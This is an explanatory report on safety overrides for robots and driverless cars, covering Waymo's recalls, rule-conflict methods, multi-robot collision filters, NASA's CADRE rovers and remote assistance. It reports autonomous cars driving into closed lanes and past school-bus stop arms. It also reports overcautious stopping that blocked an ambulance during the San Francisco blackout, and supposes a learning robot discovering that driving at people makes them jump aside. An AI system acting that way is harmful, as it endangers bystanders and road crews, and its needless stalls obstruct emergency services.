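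Other methods replace a fixed assumption with a measurement. According to Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, monitors usually assume a constant human speed, which causes needless stops. Their safety filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during an emergency stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that several research systems can keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away by continuously tracking the whole body.

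Himmelsbach and colleagues would let the robot keep a smaller distance from machines than from people, since a collision with a delivery cart costs only money. They tell the two apart with thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away. But clothing and helmets hide much of the body's heat, so the robot can mistake a heavily dressed person for a machine. A fixed rule that treats everything as a person avoids this error but wastes time around carts.

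### Waymo and the closed lanes

A driverless car follows many more rules than a robot arm, and some of them conflict. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in six events on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said that in these seven cases the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled signs, lights and police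 in the distance and said the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began installing new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also added more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

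Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo counted eight such events between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101.

The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past a *traffic break*. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

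Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but was still developing the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

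### Misreading a rule's conditions or misranking the rule

A car that doesn't know a lane is closed will enter it however high the rule against closed lanes ranks. A car that knows and enters anyway needs a different ranking, and better perception won't help it. The published facts separate the two errors only in part:

| Event | Published cause | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | did not recognize ramp closure signs | recognition |
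| Bay Area, 18 May | put other hazards first "and/or" did not recognize the zone | ranking, recognition or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November | improperly recognized and failed to avoid closed lanes | recognition, perhaps with another error |
| Traffic break, 6 November | none published | unknown |

The June remedy is the best evidence of a ranking error, because Waymo would have had little reason to change a ranking that worked. The autumn events don't show that the new ranking failed. The November filing, which Wilkins quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), puts recognition first, so the new ranking may have worked whenever a car noticed the closure. Engineers with the recordings could test this by replaying each event with the label "closed lane" inserted by hand. If the simulated car still entered the lane, the ranking would be at fault.

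An earlier recall of Waymo's cars shows a ranking error more clearly. Their rule against impeding priority vehicles, including school buses, overrode the rule that keeps them stopped while a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some cars stopped for a bus, then drove past the stop arm because their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

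Both rules had been in the software for some time, but this behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and the cars began to classify themselves as obstacles. A ranking error can therefore stay hidden until an update elsewhere in the software creates a scene in which it matters. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and by 17 November 2025 it had changed the software so that staying stopped took priority. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into further cases, most of them from after the remedy, so the change evidently didn't solve the whole problem.

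A car can also recognize a hazard and respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo doesn't explain why the car didn't stop, but one plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

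Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) on a wet road when it detects stopped traffic in its lane. Beside it is a lane closed off by cones, with no workers in view. The car takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 75 m to stop. If the traffic is 90 m away, it can stop. If the traffic is 60 m away, it will hit the last vehicle at 12 m/s. The software estimates these chances of a collision:

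| Option | Traffic 90 m away | Traffic 60 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.2% (another car may hit it from behind) | 100% |
| Enter the closed lane | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A sensible car would brake at 90 m and enter the closed lane at 60 m.

Under a **strict priority order**, the software compares the options on the most important rule and considers the next rule only to break a tie. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of closed lanes, the car drives between the cones even at 90 m, because the collision risk is 0.1% there and 0.2% if it stays out. Something like this may have happened in May, although Waymo hasn't published how its ranking works. With the order reversed, the car stays out of the closed lane at 60 m and crashes. Designers can get the right answer in both cases by putting collisions first and treating all collision risks below, say, 1% as equal, but the result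 then depends on the threshold they choose.

With **weighted costs**, the software adds up the penalties for each option and picks the lowest total. For example, a collision might add 1,000 points, entering a closed lane 5 and each second of delay 0.02. At 90 m, braking has a 0.002 chance of a collision and scores 2 points, while the closed lane scores 6 (1 for collision risk and 5 for entering), so the car brakes (the delay is too short to matter). At 60 m, braking scores 1,000 points, so the car enters the closed lane. Both choices are right, and neither requires a threshold. But because the penalties are summed, enough small inconveniences can outweigh a safety rule. Once the car has stopped safely in the queue, an expected wait of more than 300 s adds more than 6 points, and the car drives through the cones to save time.

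A **rulebook** is a set of rules in a *partial order*, meaning that some rules rank above others but some pairs have no ranking. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores how badly each plan violates it. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

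Suppose that avoiding collisions (again ignoring risks below 1%) ranks above both "stay out of closed lanes" and "don't block emergency vehicles", that those two are unranked against each other, and that delay comes last. The car then chooses correctly at 90 m and at 60 m, and it never enters the closed lane just to save time. But if an ambulance comes up behind the stopped car, staying breaks one of the unranked rules and moving breaks the other, so the rulebook gives no answer. A car that waits for one may block the ambulance, as other cars have blocked emergency crews. Weighted costs always produce an answer, even for conflicts that nobody has thought about, whereas a rulebook lets engineers list the unranked pairs before deployment and decide each one deliberately.

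**Minimum-violation planning** deals with scenes in which every available plan breaks a rule. Jana Tumova and colleagues described a version in 2013 in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*. Suppose a broken-down truck permanently blocks the lane and the only way past is through the cones. A planner that rejects every violation leaves the car there. A minimum-violation planner might choose a plan that spends 4 s in the closed lane over one that spends 100 s there. It still needs a ranking to decide which rule to break and a good measure of how badly a plan breaks it. Time in the closed lane is a poor measure if the 4 s plan passes within a metre of a worker and the 100 s plan passes nobody.

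All four methods also rely on the 0.1% risk for the closed lane, which the car is least able to estimate. Road crews put out cones because there may be people, holes or reversing trucks further on that an approaching driver can't see yet. If the true risk were 5%, entering at 60 m would still be right, but a ranking that sends the car through the cones at 90 m would be much worse than it looked.

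### Rules in ordinary language

When a robot runs on a large AI model, engineers can give it rules in plain English, such as that it must not hand a hot drink to a small child. A distance formula can't cover this case, because the robot may break the rule without colliding with anything. Researchers call this *semantic safety* because the danger depends on what the objects are and what people do with them.

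In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, a test of this ability, with the paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used AI models to generate undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The model being tested must judge whether an action is acceptable, with or without a *constitution* (a written list of rules). The researchers also used software to write and amend the constitutions. For example, if the rule "never hand anyone a knife" wrongly stops a robot from helping a cook, an amendment could add an exception.

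A generated constitution gave the best result, 84.3% agreement with human judgements, which was better than a human-written constitution or none. That leaves about one disagreement in six, on a test designed to include problematic situations. These scores are from early 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

A second version of the benchmark, released later in 2025 with *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous. The videos test whether a model notices the risk and triggers an intervention, which is closer to a monitor's job than judging a written description.

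Even a perfect score would leave two problems for a robot near people. First, each exception in a constitution gives the robot something else to recognize, such as whether the person asking for the knife is a cook or a child, so better rules can lead to more recognition errors. Second, a large model may be too slow. If it takes one second to answer, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m, more than the separation distance in the first example. Rules in ordinary language are better suited to deciding whether to start a task than to stopping an arm that is already moving.

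### The case for fixed rules

The separation formula is crude, but an inspector can check it with a stopwatch and a tape measure. If the arm takes 0.5 s to stop instead of 0.3 s, anyone can work out that 1.19 m is too short. After an accident, investigators can establish whether the robot kept its distance, and if it did, which assumption was false. It is much harder to do this with a learned judgement or a sum of 50 weighted costs. (This is also why standards consist largely of such rules.)

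Fixed rules also help people nearby. A worker soon learns where a robot arm slows down and can plan around it, but a robot that adjusts its distance based on its own predictions may behave differently in two scenes that look the same to the worker. A road crew behind a row of cones needs to know that traffic will stay on the other side, whatever risk each car calculates.

The school-bus case is a good argument for keeping a few rules outside the planner. If a separate shield had removed every option except standing still while a stop arm was out, the update to the prediction software could have misled the planner without making the car move. The shield would only have needed to recognize the bus, which the cars evidently could do, because they had stopped or were already stopping for it. With such a shield, though, a bus whose stop arm had jammed open would keep the car in place until someone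 with the authority to overrule the shield released it.

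## Robots exploring together or among people

Unlike a wall, another robot or a person reacts to what a robot does, and the reaction can make a safe manoeuvre dangerous or open a gap where there was none.

### How a team divides the work

An exploring robot usually keeps a map of small cells, each marked as free, occupied or unknown. A *frontier* is a boundary between free and unknown cells. The robot drives to a frontier, its sensors fill in some of the cells beyond it, and the frontier moves outwards. The job ends when the robot can't reach any more frontiers.

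A team also has to decide which robot goes where. Suppose two carts are in a hall with two unexplored doorways. Cart A is 5 m from the left doorway and 6 m from the right one. Cart B is 3 m from the left and 9 m from the right. If each drives to its nearest doorway, both go left and get in each other's way. Sending A right and B left takes 9 m of driving, while the opposite assignment takes 14 m. A central computer can compare these totals for the whole team. The carts can also do the calculation separately, but if a message arrives late, they may get different answers and go to the same doorway.

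Complete shared maps would make this easier, but they are large. Mapping a 24 m by 18 m hall in 5 cm cells takes about 173,000 cells, whereas a robot's position and a short list of frontiers fit in a few hundred bytes. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEAMLiS*, a study of exploring drones, that many teams therefore share only positions and selected frontiers. A robot may then receive a goal outside its own map.

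Some teams must also stay in radio contact, so an override that protects one robot can cut another off from contact. If each radio reaches 50 m, three robots in a chain can work up to 150 m from their base, but the nearer two have to stay in place as relays. If an override makes the middle robot back away 10 m from a hazard, the farthest one loses contact.

### NASA's CADRE rovers

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has built three rovers to test this kind of teamwork on the Moon in a mission called CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration). According to JPL's *CADRE*, each rover is about the size of a carry-on bag and has solar panels, stereo cameras and a ground-penetrating radar. The rovers communicate by radio with one another and with a base station on their lander. They are to spend one lunar daytime, about 14 Earth days, in the Reiner Gamma region on the Moon's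 near side.

In *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, Kanjumba (2026) describes a team of rovers that work out how to explore an area that people choose. The rovers elect a leader, assign themselves tasks and change the plan as a group when one of them runs low on charge. Nobody on Earth approves each turn. In ground tests, the rovers replanned together around unexpected obstacles, and the whole team paused when one battery ran low.

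Pausing together makes sense for measurements that need several rovers at once, such as radar signals that one rover sends and the others pick up. But larger teams lose more working time this way. If each rover has to pause 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the whole team stops whenever one does, a team of three works 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time and a team of ten only 35%.

Heat also stops the rovers. The midday surface near the Moon's equator can exceed 110 °C, and the rovers' own computers add more heat. JPL plans for the rovers to run in half-hour cycles of waking and sleeping. They shut down together to cool off and recharge, and when they wake they compare their condition and elect a leader again.

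Losing contact with Earth shouldn't stop the rovers, since they don't need its commands. Kanjumba points out that a team that waits for instructions uses up stored energy during every blackout and gets nothing done. Losing contact with one another is harder to handle. When a rover stops transmitting, the others can't determine whether it has broken down or is behind a rise. If they wait for it indefinitely, one failed radio ends the mission, but if they carry on, they have to treat it as an obstacle that could start moving again.

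As of December 2026, CADRE hasn't left Earth, so all the evidence on how well its rovers cooperate comes from tests on Earth. JPL's *NASA’s Mini Rover Team Is Packed for Lunar Journey* (2025) reports that the rovers reached Houston that February, where Intuitive Machines was to attach them to its IM-3 lander. The launch has since slipped to early 2027 on NASA's schedule, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), and Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives the company's target as March or April.

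### Exploring with a narrow view

An exploring drone can fly in one direction while its camera points in another, because the camera gathers the most new information when it points at unexplored space. The route planner usually treats unknown cells as free, since otherwise the drone could never enter them. The drone may therefore fly towards an obstacle that its camera detects too late for it to stop. An ordinary safety filter can't prevent this, because it avoids only the obstacles on the drone's map.

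SEAMLiS adds an override for the camera. It finds the point where the planned path leaves known free space and calculates a margin:

*m* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) − *v* × *θ*/*ω*

Here *d* is the distance along the path to that point, *v* the drone's top speed, *b* its braking rate, *θ* the angle by which the point lies outside the camera's view, and *ω* the drone's fastest turning rate. The second term is the braking distance, and the third is how far the drone flies while it turns to bring the point into view.

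The simulated drones flew at up to 1.5 m/s and braked at 2 m/s², so they needed 0.56 m to stop. A drone turning at 120° per second needs half a second to look at a point 60° outside its view, and at top speed it covers 0.75 m while turning. To leave room to stop, it must start turning at least 1.31 m from the point.

The rest resembles Simplex. The advanced controller points the camera wherever it will reveal the most new space, and the backup turns it towards the direction of travel. At each step, the software simulates running the advanced controller for a while and then switching to the backup. It leaves the advanced controller in control only if the margin never becomes negative in the simulation. A separate barrier filter steers the drone around its teammates and any obstacles it has seen.

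Kim, Kumar and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials for each setting, with 5 to 25 hidden obstacles in a 24 m by 18 m space. A trial succeeded if the team mapped 98% of the free space within a time limit and without a collision. These are the results with the simpler of two methods for dividing frontiers:

| Drones | Camera seeks new space | Camera faces forward | SEAMLiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% succeeded, in 109 s | none succeeded, none collided | 100% succeeded, in 140 s |
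| 2 | 53% succeeded, 47% collided | none succeeded, none collided | 100% succeeded, in 60 s |
| 3 | 100% collided | none succeeded, none collided | 100% succeeded, in 49 s |

Drones that always faced forward never crashed, but they didn't finish in time. Drones using SEAMLiS finished in time without crashing, although a single drone using it was 29% slower than one whose camera was free to look around.

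How the team divides frontiers among its robots also affects safety. When teams of three pointed their cameras toward unexplored space, they collided in every trial with the first method but in 41% of trials with the second, which assigns goals more carefully.

The three-drone results need some caution because the 100 trials may have been nearly identical. The researchers also counted how often drones entered space they hadn't yet seen, and the three-drone averages per drone are 2.33, 0 and 4.33. Each is a whole number divided by three, as a single trial with three drones would produce. SEAMLiS drones still entered unseen space, which the method is supposed to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the simulation's time steps and its simplified map.

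They also flew two real miniature drones around an obstacle 60 cm wide. The drones had no cameras, so a motion-tracking system calculated what each would have seen. When the simulated cameras rotated at a constant rate, one drone hit the obstacle even though its teammate had already detected it, because the drones didn't share obstacle positions. With SEAMLiS, both avoided it. The safety proof doesn't cover this flight because it requires a sensing range longer than the braking distance. These drones had a sensing range of 0.25 m but needed 0.61 m to stop from their top speed, though they presumably flew more slowly.

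Sending teammates the position of each new obstacle would take only a few numbers and would have prevented this crash. But a drone that relied on these messages would inherit its teammate's position errors, and it would still need to detect obstacles itself when the radio failed.

### Two carts head-on

Suppose two carts are driving towards each other along an aisle at 2 m/s, and each needs 1.6 m to stop. If both brake at once, they need 3.2 m between them. If only one brakes, it takes 1.3 s to stop, and the other travels 2.6 m in that time. The braking cart therefore needs a gap of 1.6 + 2.6 = 4.2 m to be at rest on contact, and the other still hits it at 2 m/s. A longer gap only delays the collision, so the first cart has to reverse or leave the aisle to be safe from a cart that keeps coming.

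With a gap of 3.2 m, the carts are in a recoverable state as a pair, but neither can keep itself safe alone. If one fails to brake, they collide after 0.9 s with a closing speed of 2.8 m/s. A monitor could check whether the other cart is slowing down, but the check also takes time. Half a second after the first cart should have started to react, only 1.2 m of the gap is left, and the first cart is still moving at 1.6 m/s.

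Safety filters usually give each robot an explicit share of the work of avoiding a collision. The barrier condition for a pair of robots limits how fast the gap between them may shrink, which depends on both robots' commands. Since neither has access to the other's next command, each takes half of the condition. For example, if two carts must slow their approach by a combined 3 m/s², each brakes at 1.5 m/s². Together they meet the full condition, but if one does not brake, the other would have to brake at 3 m/s², which is more than the 2 m/s² its brakes can manage.

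One side may fail to do its part for many ordinary reasons. Its brakes may be worn, or it may not have detected the other cart. It may come from another manufacturer and run software that assumes it has right of way. A person in the aisle has not agreed to any division of responsibility.

### Robots with different abilities

Splitting the required braking equally can fail even when every robot cooperates. If two robots must supply 3 m/s² between them, a heavily loaded cart that can brake at only 1 m/s² can't supply its 1.5 m/s² share, even if the other robot could supply the remaining 2 m/s². A robot with several neighbours may also face conflicting barrier constraints, like the cart between the wall and the person walking close behind it.

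Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, replace the question of who does how much with a test of whether everybody can still stop. Each robot has a stopping manoeuvre suited to its own mechanics. A car-like robot, for example, can't turn on the spot, and it loses its ability to turn as it slows down. At each step, the filter works like this:

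1. Each robot proposes a command, using an ordinary barrier filter with equal halves.
2. The software links any two robots with less than 3 m of clearance between them. Robots connected through a chain of such links form a group.
3. It predicts where the commands would take the group in one step, and checks whether every linked pair could then stop without getting too close.
4. If a pair fails, it mixes every command in the group with that robot's stopping command. It starts with 10% of the stopping command and increases the share until all pairs pass.

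If the group could stop safely before the step, a full stop always passes, so the filter never runs out of options.

All robots in a group use the same mixing proportion. If each set its own, a robot might approve its command on the assumption that its neighbour would brake equally hard, even though the neighbour would brake less. In trials with separate proportions, such mismatches left a pair unable to stop safely in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and in 26 of 50 with 30.

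They compared five methods with 30 simulated robots of five types, which started and finished at random places in an 11 m by 11 m area:

| Method | Robots that arrived safely | Trials in which a pair got too close |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-aware filter | 85.6% | 0% |
| Same filter, with one braking model for all robots | 74.9% | 28% |
| Barrier filter with equal halves | 79.5% | 86% |
| Backup barrier functions | 58.1% | 84% |
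| Neighbours treated as worst-case obstacles | 5.1% | 100% |

In dense traffic, assuming the worst about every neighbour (the last row) probably rules out every available command, and a filter with no permitted command can't protect the robot. This is the most surprising row, because such a cautious assumption ought at least to be safe.

The capability-aware filter traded some progress for safety. About 14% of the robots hadn't arrived after 50 s, compared with 10% under the ordinary barrier filter. One tight encounter also slows every robot in the group, even those far away. The guarantee depends on all robots running the filter and agreeing on the proportion, and on each pair being able to stop when it first comes within range. In a small physical test with five robots crossing the middle of a room at up to 0.3 m/s, all of them reached their goals with the new filter, but there was a collision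 without it.

### Settling who goes first

Two carts that stop before colliding in a narrow aisle are safe but may be deadlocked. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, distinguish deadlock from *livelock*, in which robots keep adjusting their movements without getting anywhere, like two people who meet in a corridor and both step to the same side several times. In both deadlock and livelock, the robots have not settled which goes first.

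The simplest remedy is a fixed order, such as letting the robot with the lowest serial number go first. But if that robot breaks down before the crossing, the others wait for it indefinitely.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use preferences instead of a fixed order. Their robots drive along straight corridors that meet at one crossing. A central controller allows at most one robot at a time inside a zone around the crossing, and the zone's size depends on the robots' stopping distances. The controller weighs two aims when it picks accelerations. It stays close to what each robot wants to do, and it follows a table of *yielding preferences*, which says for each pair which robot should give way. For robots 1 and 2, with accelerations *u*₁ and *u*₂, the part of the cost that favours one robot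 is proportional to

−(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

where *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁ are the two entries in the table. If *q*₁₂ is larger, the controller lowers the cost by letting robot 1 accelerate more than robot 2. This starts to separate the robots well before the safety condition requires either of them to brake.

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots can't all stand still forever if each robot's own controller tells it to drive on whenever all of them have stopped, and if at least one robot has preference over every other. The commands then can't all be zero at a standstill, so at least one robot moves. The proof doesn't cover livelock or how long a robot may have to wait.

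In simulation, two robots started 30 m from the crossing, and swapping the preferences reversed their crossing order. In another run, the favoured robot failed 10 m from the centre and braked to a stop, and the other robot, which had been giving way, went first. If the favoured robot fails inside the zone, the other stops at the edge, which is safe but leaves it stuck. The method also needs a central computer in contact with every robot.

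In Sinhmar and colleagues' method, each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed, without a central computer, radio messages or preset preferences. It estimates when it and each neighbour will enter and leave the area where their paths cross. If these periods overlap, the robot due to arrive first speeds up a little and the other slows down, which widens the gap between their arrival times. In a serious conflict, both robots respond more strongly until the order is clear. Even a tiny initial difference in arrival times is enough to start the process.

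This provably prevents collisions, deadlock and livelock if the robots can see far enough and change speed quickly enough. The proof also assumes that the robots react to one another in a particular way, so it doesn't cover a cart that holds its speed regardless. Changing speed also can't help two carts that meet head-on in an aisle, because their paths overlap along its whole length and one of them needs a new route.

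### The freezing robot

A single robot that predicts each person's movements separately may rate every path through a crowd as unsafe and stop, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the *freezing robot problem*.

Growing uncertainty about where people will move is one cause. Suppose two people, each 0.5 m wide, are walking towards a cart in a corridor 4 m wide. One is centred 1 m from the left wall and the other 1 m from the right, which leaves a 1.5 m gap between them, easily enough for the 0.6 m wide cart. But if the software allows each person to drift sideways by up to 0.3 m every second, then after three seconds each might occupy any part of a strip 2.3 m wide. The two strips cover the entire corridor, so the cart stops.

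Better predictions would fix this case, but Trautman and Krause argued that they aren't enough in general. If four people walk abreast in that corridor, evenly spaced, they leave five gaps of 0.4 m. Even if the cart predicted their paths perfectly, it couldn't fit through any of the gaps. Yet if two neighbours each moved 0.1 m aside, the cart could just fit between them. People make such adjustments for one another all the time, but a model that treats each person as an independent hazard doesn't account for them.

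Their solution predicts the robot's path and everybody else's together. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, which gives every possible path a probability. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − *α* × e^(−*r*²/(2*s*²))

where *r* is the distance between the two, *s* sets how much room people like to keep, and *α* is a number up to 1 that sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* = 1 and *s* = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.08 at a distance of 0.2 m and 0.86 at 1 m. A future in which somebody walks into the cart therefore becomes much less likely than one in which both move aside a little. The software picks the most probable combination, and the cart follows its own part of it. In the example with four people, that could be a path through a gap that doesn't exist yet.

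Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria, reported in 2015. At about 0.8 people per square metre, an improved version of their method performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but not their cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the improved version. A simpler planner, which only reacted to people's current positions, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

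These results show that ignoring cooperation is not always the cautious choice. A robot that stops or swerves unpredictably in a moving crowd gets in people's way. The simulated robots that treated their neighbours as worst-case obstacles had a similar problem.

### Relying on people to make way

A robot that expects people to move aside transfers some of the risk to them. They haven't agreed to this, and the people least able to step aside, such as small children and people who are blind or use walking frames, are also the ones a collision would hurt most. An average over cafeteria visitors is weak evidence about them. If a cart passes 1,000 people a day on paths that work only if they give way, and one in 200 doesn't notice it, then five people a day won't move aside as its plan requires.

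People impose the same risk on one another whenever they walk through a crowd, but a person who sees that somebody hasn't noticed them can usually stop within a step, and a loaded cart may not be able to. A robot that learns from experience could also discover that people jump out of the way if it drives straight at them, and its records would then show fast trips and no collisions.

Engineers can reduce the problem by using the cooperative model only to choose a path, while an override assumes that nobody will yield. The cart can head for a gap that hasn't opened yet, as long as it can stop if the gap stays closed. This limits its speed. At 0.8 people per square metre, people are about 1.1 m apart. The cart must be able to stop before someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers that distance, so it can travel at no more than about 0.6 m/s. Someone who isn't looking could still walk into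 the stationary cart, but that is much less dangerous than being run over.

The slower cart then depends on people's cooperation to make progress, but depends on it much less to avoid hurting them. It may still freeze in a denser crowd, where people come closer than the override permits. Designers have to decide whether the cart should wait, which can block a corridor or an exit, or move with smaller safety margins around people who had no say in that decision.

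### Shields for several robots

Shields have the same difficulty when several robots learn at once, because whether one robot's action is safe depends on what the others choose. Two carts beside an empty space can each enter it safely, but not at the same time.

A *central shield* checks the robots' actions together. The two carts have four combinations of entering and waiting, and the shield blocks only the one in which both enter. This leaves the robots as much freedom as safety allows, but the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, one cart has 400 positions, three carts have 400³ = 64 million combinations of positions, and five have about 10 trillion. If each cart can take five actions, the shield must also check 3,125 joint actions for each combination of the five carts' positions.

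Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), compared a central shield with a *factored* one, which gives each part of the map its own shield. Both kept the learning agents safe in their tests, and the factored shield worked with more agents. If the grid above is split into 16 regions of 25 cells, with at most two carts in each region, each shield handles only about 600 combinations. But the shields have to coordinate at the borders. A cart may enter a region only if there is room for it, so two full regions can deadlock if all their carts need to swap places.

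Both designs need communication, since a shield must receive information about what several robots are about to do. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis show how to turn a central shield into separate ones that the robots can use without exchanging messages. This gives the robots less freedom. Neither cart can find out what the other is about to do, so at least one must be barred in advance from entering the space. If the shields always give cart A the space, only two of the three safe combinations remain, and cart B can't enter even when A has broken down and the space will stay empty.

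## Overrides that wait for a human answer

If a cart's shield reserves a space for another cart and that other cart breaks down, the first cart could wait beside the space all day, even though anyone looking at the scene would know it was free. For this reason, many robots can stop when they are uncertain, send a question to a person and wait for the answer.

For a cart that meets a plastic strip curtain in a doorway, the sequence might be:

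1. Trigger: the monitor can't determine whether the curtain is solid, so the cart stops.
2. Request: the cart sends camera images and a narrow question, such as whether it can drive through.
3. Queue: the question waits until somebody on duty is free.
4. Answer: that person looks at the images and replies.
5. Resumption: the cart checks the reply against its current sensor readings, then follows it or rejects it.

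The person may need only ten seconds, but the cart stands still through all five steps. The place where it stops has to stay safe for as long as the queue lasts, which the cart can't control.

### Advising, driving and taking over

California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In a third arrangement, the person is inside the vehicle.

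| Arrangement | What the person does | Effect of a slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | answers a question or sets a new goal, while the software keeps driving | the robot waits longer |
| Remote driving | steers or brakes from a distance in real time | commands arrive after the scene has changed |
| On-board takeover | watches from the driver's seat and takes the controls when needed | the vehicle continues into danger |

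Waymo relies mainly on remote assistance. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which is based on replies from seven companies. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help.

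The companies that gave average transmission delays reported about 0.1 to 0.3 s each way. With a delay of 0.25 s each way, a remotely driven car at 10 mph travels 2.2 m before any response to a new hazard can reach it, even if the driver reacts instantly. That half second hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for an operator's answer, but the car can be in the queue for minutes.

Remote assistance is most useful when a stopped car can safely wait. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. By contrast, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had started to pull over before its remote staff could connect.

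### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer before moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the check had worked well in smaller outages.

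Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the state utilities commission. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
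| about 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo's hotline to move that car |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire |
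| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of obstruction to the city reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

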